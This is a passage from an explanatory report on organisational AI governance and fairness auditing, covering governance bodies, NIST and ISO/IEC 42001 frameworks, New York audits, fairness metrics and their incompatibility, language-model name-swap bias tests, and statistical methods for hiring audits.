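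A central committee can apply one standard across the organisation and notice when several units buy the same flawed product, but it is slower, and its members may know little about the work a tool affects. It also needs authority. New York City has a citywide steering committee for AI, but the city's risk assessments have been consultative or voluntary, so an agency can avoid one.

An external ethics board brings in expertise and people whose careers do not depend on the product. But management usually appoints the members, decides what they see and is free to ignore them. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technology. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council little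 more than a week after announcing it.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a board that lasted longer and exerted some influence. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so at that time. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon still announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools. It paused the project only amid public criticism and the threat of resignations, and nine board members resigned.

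For most organisations, a mixture of these works better than any one alone. The business unit owns the system, a central office must approve any system in the top risk levels, and outside experts review those systems and publish their findings. Canada's directive divides the work roughly this way. Its weakness is that a department can score its own system at the lowest level and so avoid outside review, as happened with the benefits model.

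### Purchasing terms, records and training

An organisation that buys a system needs the right to inspect it. Canada's directive requires departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems, including every released version, when needed for an audit, investigation or court case. They must also be able to authorise outsiders to do the testing. Without such terms, an organisation may be unable to investigate a complaint about a tool it uses. New York's prison service bought a system that monitors prisoners' phone calls under a contract that did not address reducing bias, even though a biased result could lead to an unfair investigation of a prisoner.

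Records should show a decision's inputs and output, the version of the system used, and what any human reviewer did, so that the organisation can reconstruct the decision later. Employment and Social Development Canada records which version of its model produced each result, so it can find the claims affected by a faulty version. The department also logs overrides, unlike the lender Earnest, but had no process for granting and withdrawing access to the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of draft amendments, would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and to use these records to find and correct problems. For example, a rise in overrides for one type of case can reveal a fault that no individual reviewer would see.

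Training should depend on what a person does with the system. Everyone needs to recognise AI tools and know how to report them, while a reviewer also needs to know where a particular tool tends to fail. In April 2026 New York extended AI training to its entire state workforce of more than 100,000 people, according to New York Public Personnel Law's *Artificial Intelligence [AI] education and training now available* (2026). A general course can help the state find unreported tools, but a prison officer would need separate training to learn which accents a call-monitoring system mishears.

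### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Many organisations follow a published framework instead of designing their own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) for voluntary use by any organisation. It groups the work into four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks down into outcomes that an organisation should achieve.

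- Govern covers policies, the inventory, roles, training, suppliers, and procedures for retiring systems. It also makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk.
- Map means describing the system's purpose, users, limits and possible effects. The organisation then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead at all.
- Measure means testing for accuracy, safety, security, privacy and bias, both before launch and in use, and recording which risks the organisation cannot measure.
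- Manage means setting priorities among the risks, responding to them and recovering from failures, as arc42's *NIST AI RMF* summarises it.

Under govern, the bank with the CV screener would name the head of recruitment as the tool's owner and give a risk officer the power to refuse it. Under map, the bank would find out, among other things, which applicants the tool was not built for. Under measure, it would compare selection rates between groups, and under manage, it would decide whether to fix, restrict or drop the tool.

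Organisations can choose which of these outcomes to pursue, because NIST does not present them as a checklist. This makes the framework easy to adopt, but an organisation that says it follows the framework may have a thorough programme or a thin one. NIST is now revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. RiskTemplate, a vendor of compliance templates, expects the four functions to survive largely intact (*NIST AI RMF 1.1*, 2026). The current text also calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias. Discrimination law will still apply if NIST weakens that passage.

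ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, its term for a governance system. An organisation can pay an outside body to check whether it meets them. Top management must set a policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess risks and impacts, decide how to treat them, run internal audits, review the results and correct what fails. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. Related standards give guidance on AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and impact assessments (ISO/IEC 42005), and set rules for the certifying bodies (ISO/IEC 42006).

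The practical difference is that a company can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show customers, whereas NIST does not certify anyone. But the certificate covers the management system within a scope that the company defines, which may leave out some of its products. It does not show that any particular hiring tool is accurate or fair, or that the company complies with the EU AI Act. As Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out, ISO/IEC 42001, like the Act, gives little guidance on how to measure fairness. Two certified companies can therefore apply very different tests.

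### What auditors found in New York

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, has audited how public agencies govern their AI. These audits are separate from his office's audit of how New York City enforces its hiring law, Local Law 144. They are useful evidence because the auditors examined agencies' practices as well as their policies.

DiNapoli's 2025 audit of the state covered January 2019 to November 2024 and examined four agencies, responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. The state had an eight-page AI policy with two sentences on managing bias, and no inventory of the systems in use, Government Technology reports. None of the four agencies had periodically reviewed their AI for accuracy and bias. Only the DMV had a policy requiring review, and the agency lacked specific procedures to enforce it, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight*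 (2025). DiNapoli told Bay News 9 that the state's policy "leaves agencies free to determine what is, or is not, responsible use of AI".

The auditors made seven recommendations, which the technology office and several agencies said they would adopt or consider. The DMV disputed some findings but agreed to make changes. The technology office had already updated its policy in March 2025 in response to the findings. The auditors predicted that an inventory the state was preparing would miss some uses of AI, and New York Focus later described gaps in agencies' reporting.

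New York City has had longer to respond. DiNapoli's 2023 audit, covering 2019 to 2022, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" at a sample of agencies that included the police and the education department. Agencies had to report certain uses of AI each year, but no rules governed how they used it. A follow-up that his office published on 27 August 2026 found that the city had partially implemented each of the audit's three recommendations.

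City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up its steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks. It still had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for ensuring data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to evaluate agencies' tools and handle complaints. The law required the city to create it by June 2026, but by late summer the city had announced little beyond six budgeted positions.

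The city's own progress reports are more positive. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2024) lists 30 of 37 planned actions as begun or completed within a year. Both accounts can be accurate, because starting an action is much easier than testing every tool for bias. The city also points out that its annual list of algorithmic tools, published in March 2026, was its longest yet. That could reflect better reporting, more use of AI, or both.

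None of this shows whether fewer New Yorkers suffered wrong or discriminatory decisions, because the auditors checked whether controls existed and whether agencies followed them. The case for certification also lacks evidence about harm. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* noted a lack of quantitative evidence even on whether internal monitoring goes with better compliance, and a certificate is even less directly connected to harm. Simply comparing incidents at certified and uncertified companies would not show whether certification works. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, which would make it look effective even if it did nothing. They may also record more of their incidents, which would make it look harmful. A convincing study would follow similar companies before and after certification and count harms in the same way at all of them. Until someone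 does this, a company's report that its governance programme has reduced incidents is weak evidence that the programme caused the reduction.

### Are these programmes for show?

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for governance that improves an organisation's reputation without changing what it does. Companies have an incentive to do this because they can announce a committee, a set of principles or a certificate immediately, while refusing a profitable product costs them money. Google's council ended before it had given any advice. The same thing can happen with a mandatory form. In the Canadian benefits assessment, a department met the requirement with pasted text and contradictory answers.

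Defenders reply that even imperfect paperwork gives outsiders something to check. Anyone can find the contradictions in the Canadian assessment because the government requires departments to publish the results. DiNapoli similarly argues for regular independent audits, which can test whether agencies follow their written principles (reposted in New York Public Personnel Law's *New York State needs better oversight* (2025)). He has also proposed a law to require such audits for state agencies.

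The reply is sound only if somebody does the checking and can act on the result. Publication alone has not satisfied the people who follow Canada's system most closely, who called for better assessments, stronger oversight, and an examination of whether the existing requirements work in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*. To find out whether a programme affects decisions, a regulator or customer can ask which systems the organisation has refused, changed or withdrawn because of it, and who made each decision. An organisation with dozens of high-risk tools and no such cases is either approving everything or has been very lucky with its suppliers.

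## Choosing a measure of fairness

The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 do not specify how to measure fairness, so an organisation has to choose a measure before it can test a system for fairness. In most real situations, no system can satisfy all the possible measures at once.

### The main measures

Most fairness measures compare a system's decisions about people with their actual outcomes. D = 1 means the system selects a person, and Y = 1 means the person has the outcome the system is meant to predict, such as repaying a loan or having a disease. Each person falls into one of four groups, one for each combination of D and Y.

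| | Has the outcome (Y = 1) | Does not have it (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected (D = 1) | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not selected (D = 0) | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The base rate, p, is the share of a group with Y = 1. The other rates come from the boxes:

- The true positive rate, TPR = TP/(TP + FN), is the share of people with the outcome whom the system selects. The false negative rate, FNR = 1 − TPR, is the share it misses.
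- The false positive rate, FPR = FP/(FP + TN), is the share of people without the outcome whom it wrongly selects.
- The positive predictive value, PPV = TP/(TP + FP), is the share of selected people who have the outcome.

Each measure in the next table requires some quantity to be the same for groups a and b. A stands for a person's group and S for their score.

| Measure | What must be equal | In symbols |
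|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | Share of the group selected | P(D=1 ∣ A=a) = P(D=1 ∣ A=b) |
| Equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) | Share selected among people with the outcome | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, A=a) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, A=b) |
| Equal error rates (equalised odds) | True positive rate and false positive rate | P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, A=b) for y = 0 and 1 |
| Equal predictive value (predictive parity) | Share with the outcome among people selected | P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, A=b) |
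| Calibration | Share with the outcome at each score | P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A=b) for every s |

Calibration and equal predictive value sound alike, but a model can satisfy the first without the second. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a predicted chance of repayment above 60%, and the predictions are accurate for both groups. If most approved applicants in one group score about 90% and most in the other about 65%, the share of approved applicants who repay will differ between the groups.

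Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. It requires similar people to get similar results: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′), where f is the score and d is how much two people differ in ways that matter to the decision. The main difficulty is defining d. Teodorescu and colleagues point out that the measure also does not address differences between groups.

Counterfactual fairness requires that the system would have made the same decision about a person had they belonged to another group. In symbols, D(A←a) = D(A←b) for that person, where D is the decision and the arrow means setting their group, A, to a or b. Belonging to another group might also have changed their schooling or address, so testing this requires a causal model of how group membership affects a person's life, and people can reasonably disagree about the model.

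### The four-fifths rule and the legal test

US employment law starts from selection rates and uses the same impact ratio as New York City's audits, each group's rate divided by the highest. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines, an employer hires 60% of White applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios are 0.85 for Black applicants, 0.80 for Hispanic applicants and 0.75 for American Indian applicants, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

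The same document calls this a rule of thumb that is "not intended as a legal definition" and shows how it can mislead. Suppose that rejecting everyone with an arrest record excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of White applicants. The impact ratio is 90/96, or 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact, because the example assumes a large national sample. When numbers are small, the rule can instead flag a gap that may be due to chance. An employer that hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75, but if it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher. The EEOC's text of the guidelines (2024) makes exceptions for both situations, and significance tests, which estimate how easily chance could produce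 a gap, help to distinguish them.

Comparing races and sexes separately can also hide a gap. A tool might select 60 of 100 White women and 60 of 100 Black men, but 40 of 100 White men and 40 of 100 Black women. Each race and each sex would then have a selection rate of 50%, but Black women would have an impact ratio of 0.67. The 1978 guidelines do not require employers to compare such subgroups. In *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring software, the EEOC took the view that adverse impact on a subgroup such as Asian women breaks the law unless the employer can justify it.

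An impact ratio does not decide a Title VII case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a claim. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. A tool with a ratio of 0.6 can therefore be lawful, and one with a ratio of 0.9 can be unlawful. Some fairness software labels this kind of ratio "disparate impact", which Watkins and Chen (2024) warn clashes with the legal term.

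In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional and that only practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. Former agency leaders say this conflicts with many years of Supreme Court decisions, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. Neither the opinion nor a rescission would repeal Title VII, and the opinion expressly does not address age discrimination, so employers still have reason to calculate the ratio.

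### Why the measures conflict

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, pN have the outcome and the system finds a share 1 − FNR of them, so TP = pN(1 − FNR). The definition of PPV gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing FP by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to show that equal predictive value and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system produces no false positives or no true positives.

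Here is the equation at work in two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| Total selected | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

In both groups, the system is equally good at finding people with the outcome, and its selections are equally reliable. But people without the outcome are four times as likely to be selected in group A as in group B. If the organisation raises group B's false positive rate to 20% while still finding 160 true positives, it adds 120 false positives and group B's PPV falls to 50%. If it selects 500 people from group B to match group A, at least 300 of them will lack the outcome.

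Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They require calibration in the strict sense that, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome, and so on for every score. They also require people with the outcome to have the same average score, y, in both groups, and people without it to have the same average score, x. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If p differs between the groups, this equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

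### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated.

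Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants and found that the two sides' figures were compatible. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would have to give Black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of White defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among White defendants. A large gap remained even at the higher cut-off for "high risk" preferred by some critics, who said ProPublica's was too low.

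The conflict matters because each error harms someone. Suppose a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence and the false positive rates are 20% for group A and 5% for group B, as in the worked example. Among people who would not reoffend, members of group A would serve about eight weeks longer on average than members of group B.

The data also have a problem that neither proof addresses. Police and courts record arrests and charges, not every crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and a perfectly calibrated score would reproduce that part.

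### How to choose

An organisation can narrow the choice by working out which error does the most harm. At DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, selection meant an investigation, so mistakes wronged honest students and the false positive rate was the figure to compare. When selection brings a job or a loan, mistakes wrong the good candidates who are turned away, so the true positive rate is more important. How a score is used matters more than what it predicts. For example, US federal courts use one reoffending score to decide who gets help to reduce their risk, so a high score may be an advantage. Predictive value and calibration matter most when a person acts on the result. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if the same score means different things for two groups, the decision-maker has a reason to treat their members differently.

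The organisation then has to ask whether it trusts the recorded outcome, Y, because errors in Y carry over into every measure that uses it. Suppose two groups each contain 100 good workers, but supervisors rate 80 of them as good in one group and 60 in the other. A model that reproduces these ratings perfectly has a measured true positive rate of 100% for both groups, but it identifies only 80% of the good workers in one and 60% in the other. Selection rates are calculated without Y, so they would show a gap here, though not the reason for it.

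The law may settle which figure comes first, as in US hiring, but it rarely settles how large a gap is acceptable. The organisation should write down its measure, its reasons and the largest gap it will accept before it sees any results. Otherwise it can try different measures until the system passes one.

The impact ratio is the natural starting point for hiring, because it matters legally and because supervisors' ratings, which exist only for people who were hired, are a poor record of who would do the job well. A low ratio should prompt the employer to ask whether the tool measures what the job requires, a question that Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, calls "evergreen" in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. The bank with the CV screener could also have recruiters assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the scores, which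 would give it a rough true positive rate for each group.

In lending, calibration is the main measure of fairness because lenders set prices by predicted risk and repayment is a more objective outcome than a supervisor's opinion. If borrowers with a predicted default rate of 5% default at that rate in one group but at 3% in another, the second group pays too much. The lender should also compare true positive rates to see whether it turns away a larger share of one group's reliable borrowers. It can only estimate these rates because it has no repayment records for the people it refused.

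Medical screening usually calls for equal true positive rates, because a missed disease is the worst error. Predictive value comes next, since false alarms lead to unnecessary procedures. Equal selection rates make little sense for a disease that is much more common in one group. For example, a hospital should not refer as many men as women for breast cancer. Medical records can also mislead, because a group with less access to testing will look healthier than it is. Some medical decisions do not fit a yes-or-no measure. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, included emergency triage, but a clinician rejected three of its labels because triage sets the order in which patients are seen and does not turn them away. Comparing the priority that equally sick patients receive is more useful for triage.

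### Name-change tests for language models

A language model that summarises or ranks CVs may have no fixed cut-off and no recorded outcomes to check against. Testers can instead give it the same application twice, changing only a name or another marker of group membership, and see whether the answer changes. Economists developed this method by testing real employers. In an experiment published in 2004, fictitious applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

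In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only one of the two candidates in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443, a difference equal to 2.12% of all pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, though two of those gaps could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. The older finding that language models prefer White applicants therefore does not hold for newer ones, but favouring Black applicants is also unequal treatment.

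A small average gap can hide how often a name changes a decision. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave two different answers in 15% of pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out in the average.

The design of a test can create a gap or conceal one. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), applications with Black names received an average rating of 2.96 and those with White names 3.39. The schedule had accidentally tied names to particular applications, so Black and White names appeared on different CVs. In the main experiment, which put every name on every application, both averages were 3.18. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage showed a reliable difference. Asking the model to rank candidates instead of rating them made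 about as much difference as the names did.

The measured gap can also depend on which marker a test uses to signal a person's group. Names hint at social class as well as race, as *AgentFairBench* acknowledges. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different markers for the same group produced gaps of different sizes, sometimes in opposite directions. Testers should therefore use several markers, such as names, pronouns and dialect, and give the model the instructions it will have in use.

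When a model writes text, counting yes and no answers is not enough to measure fairness. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely the same but the evaluative language shifted, mostly in the most extreme summaries. When another language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions were unstable in both directions, which a comparison of average selection rates might not detect.

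A name-change test keeps the rest of the application constant, so it cannot detect proxies. DUO's system would have passed because it never used names. An employer also needs the impact ratio to see how the tool treats the people who actually apply.

### The objection that parity is not justice

Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and it is easy to construct a system that satisfies a fairness measure but is still unjust. An employer that picks candidates by lottery will, on average, have equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups, while ignoring everyone's qualifications. A lender can close a gap between groups by refusing more people from the group it used to treat better, which helps nobody. A system can also reject every group at the same rate for reasons that no one can explain, because parity measures don't test whether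 the decisions themselves are justified.

The Office of Legal Counsel has a different objection to parity. It argues that the law guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes, and that monitoring the ratios pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results.

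The reply to both objections is to treat a gap as a reason to investigate, not as a conclusion. Discrimination like DUO's cannot be seen in individual files, and the Office of Legal Counsel itself accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. The objections are strong against an organisation that adjusts its system until the ratio reaches 0.8 and then stops looking, but much weaker against one that finds a ratio of 0.6, identifies the criterion responsible and checks whether the job requires it. People will still disagree about which reasons justify a gap, and someone with the authority to change the system has to decide.

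## Running a fairness audit

A fairness audit measures how a system's results differ between groups. Once an organisation has chosen its measure of fairness, the auditor selects the decisions to count, identifies each person's group, calculates each group's rates, and checks whether chance or missing data could explain the result. A poor choice at any of these steps can give a perfect score to a system that clearly fails.

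### Fixing the question

The auditor needs to write down the decision to be examined, the period, the groups and the threshold, because "Is the tool biased?" is too vague to answer. The bank with the CV screener could ask whether, among people who applied for analyst jobs in New York last year, the screener advanced any race or sex group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

The audit should use the organisation's own cut-off. For tools that give scores, New York City's Local Law 144 has auditors count the people who score above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues object in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people apply to the bank, and 550 of the White applicants and 450 of the Black applicants score above the median. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.82. If the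 bank interviews only the top 10%, made up of 140 White and 60 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.43.

The auditor also has to choose the unit of analysis, which could be a single job, all the jobs at one employer, or everything a vendor's tool has scored. Under US guidelines on employee selection, each job is analysed separately. Vendors often prefer to combine jobs because this gives larger samples and a single result to show customers.

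### Getting the data

For each application, the auditor needs the date, the job, the version of the tool, the score, the result, and the applicant's group. The organisation should already have most of this on record, but usually not the applicant's group, which is normally collected through a voluntary survey. The survey should come after the assessment, and recruiters should not see the answers.

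People who answer a demographic survey may differ from those who don't, so the auditor should compare the survey with another source where one exists. The hiring-software company pymetrics did this with records from four of its clients. About 5,600 people appeared in both datasets. Across demographic groups, they were more willing to give their race and sex to pymetrics than to the employer. This is some evidence that the survey did not miss one group in particular, but the comparison does not cover people who answered neither pymetrics nor the employer.

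When auditors have no real applicants to study, for example because the tool is new, they can run the tool on test data, such as CVs written for the purpose. This shows how the tool treats those CVs, but the CVs of people who later apply may be quite different.

### Testing whether chance explains the gap

Suppose a tool selects 80 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B. The impact ratio for group B is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, well below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule. A two-proportion z-test estimates how easily a gap of this size could arise by chance. With selection rates s₁ and s₂ and group sizes n₁ and n₂, the auditor first calculates the selection rate for both groups together:

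p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂)/(n₁ + n₂)

The test then divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂)/√[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p̂ is 130/200, or 0.65. The bottom of the fraction is √(0.65 × 0.35 × 0.02), or about 0.067, so z is 0.3/0.067, or about 4.4. If the tool had the same underlying selection rate for both groups, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. Most auditors use 1.96 as their limit. Under the same assumption, a z at least as far from zero as 4.4 would occur about once in 100,000 times.

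An auditor needs both the ratio and the test, because the ratio measures the size of a gap and the test measures how easily chance could produce it. If the tool had selected 8 of 10 people from group A and 5 of 10 from group B, the ratio would still be 0.625, but z would be only 1.4, which chance could easily produce. With 10,000 people in each group and selection rates of 52% and 50%, z is 2.8 but the ratio is 0.96, so the gap is probably real but small. When a small sample gives a low z, the audit had too few people to show whether the tool is fair.

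### How pooling can hide a gap

Now add a second job, where the same tool treats the groups the other way round.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 (group B) |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.625 (group A) |
| Both jobs together | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled figures show no gap, although each job has a large one. Someone from group B who applies for job 1 is still at a disadvantage, and the gap in one job does not legally offset the gap in the other.

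Pooling jobs can also create a gap that does not exist in any single job. Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants from every group for job 1 and 10% for job 2. If 80 people from group A apply for job 1 and 20 for job 2, the tool selects 42 of them. If 20 people from group B apply for job 1 and 80 for job 2, the tool selects 18. The pooled impact ratio is 18/42, or 0.43, only because more of group B applied for the job that is harder to get.

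Many jobs attract too few applicants to test alone, which is the argument for pooling them. A reasonable compromise is to test each job that has enough applicants separately, and to combine smaller ones only when they use the same model and cut-off. An auditor who reports a pooled figure should put the separate figures next to it.

### Four million applications screened by one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that pooling matters in practice. It uses records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Models built by pymetrics screened all the applications. The company gave the researchers the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not change or block the findings.

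Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as attention to risk and speed of processing. To build a model for a job, pymetrics had at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role play the games. It then trained the model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. The researchers counted an applicant as recommended if the model's score was above 0.5, the same cutoff the company used to report its results. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

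With all positions pooled, no racial group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The researchers then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
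|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% | 1.09% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 18.53% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 30.70% |

The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, so the number of positions differs between groups and is well below 1,746. The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received a large share of Black applicants' applications because they tended to attract more applicants. Positions with more applicants may be overrepresented among the 82 partly because a gap of a given size is easier to detect in a large group.

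Press accounts often confuse the last two columns, which give a share of applications and a share of applicants. Someone who sends one of four applications to an affected position adds only that application to the first figure, but counts as a whole person in the second. The table shows that 26% of Black applicants' applications went to such positions, and that 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), which the researchers wrote themselves, wrongly gives the 26% as a share of applicants. The headline of Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) makes the same mistake, although the article gives both figures correctly.

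Neither figure is the share of people who lost an opportunity, because the tool recommended many of the Black applicants to these positions. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that loss separately. If the tool had recommended every group for the affected positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone through. The 11,513 applications are about 7% of all those from Black applicants.

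### Correcting for many tests

An auditor who tests hundreds of positions will find some statistically significant gaps by chance. If a tool treated two groups identically in 1,000 positions, about 50 of the tests would still show a significant gap at the 5% level. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to an average of at most 5% of the positions flagged.

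Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if only chance were at work. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place k with 0.05 × k/m. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is no higher than its limit and flags that test and every test before it. Take five jobs:

| Place (k) | p-value | Limit (0.05 × k/5) | Flagged? |
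|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 | No |

The fourth job's result would have been significant if that job had been tested alone, but it was not significant when tested with the other four. In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82 (10.6%). The researchers use the lower figure as their main result, but point out that the higher one may matter just as much in law, because a regulator can investigate one employer without testing all the others.

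### What the study can and cannot establish

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers think their totals are too low as a result, because they could not count affected applicants who gave no race and could not test positions where too few applicants gave one. The missing answers could also have distorted the ratios for individual positions in either direction, if applicants who gave their race did better or worse than those who did not.

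The data end in 2022 and cover one vendor's games, so they are weak evidence about the language models that now read CVs. They are also international, with India and the United Kingdom among the most common countries of residence and London the most common city. Some of the positions that failed the four-fifths rule may therefore not be subject to US law.

Adverse impact alone does not make a tool unlawful. The researchers had no data on the final hiring decisions or on how well applicants would have done the work. Stanford HAI describes the tools as increasing racial bias, but the evidence does not show an increase because the researchers did not compare the models with another way of screening the same applicants.

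The point about method still holds, because pooling the same recommendations for the same people hid gaps that appeared when the researchers analysed the jobs separately.

### Rejection by every employer

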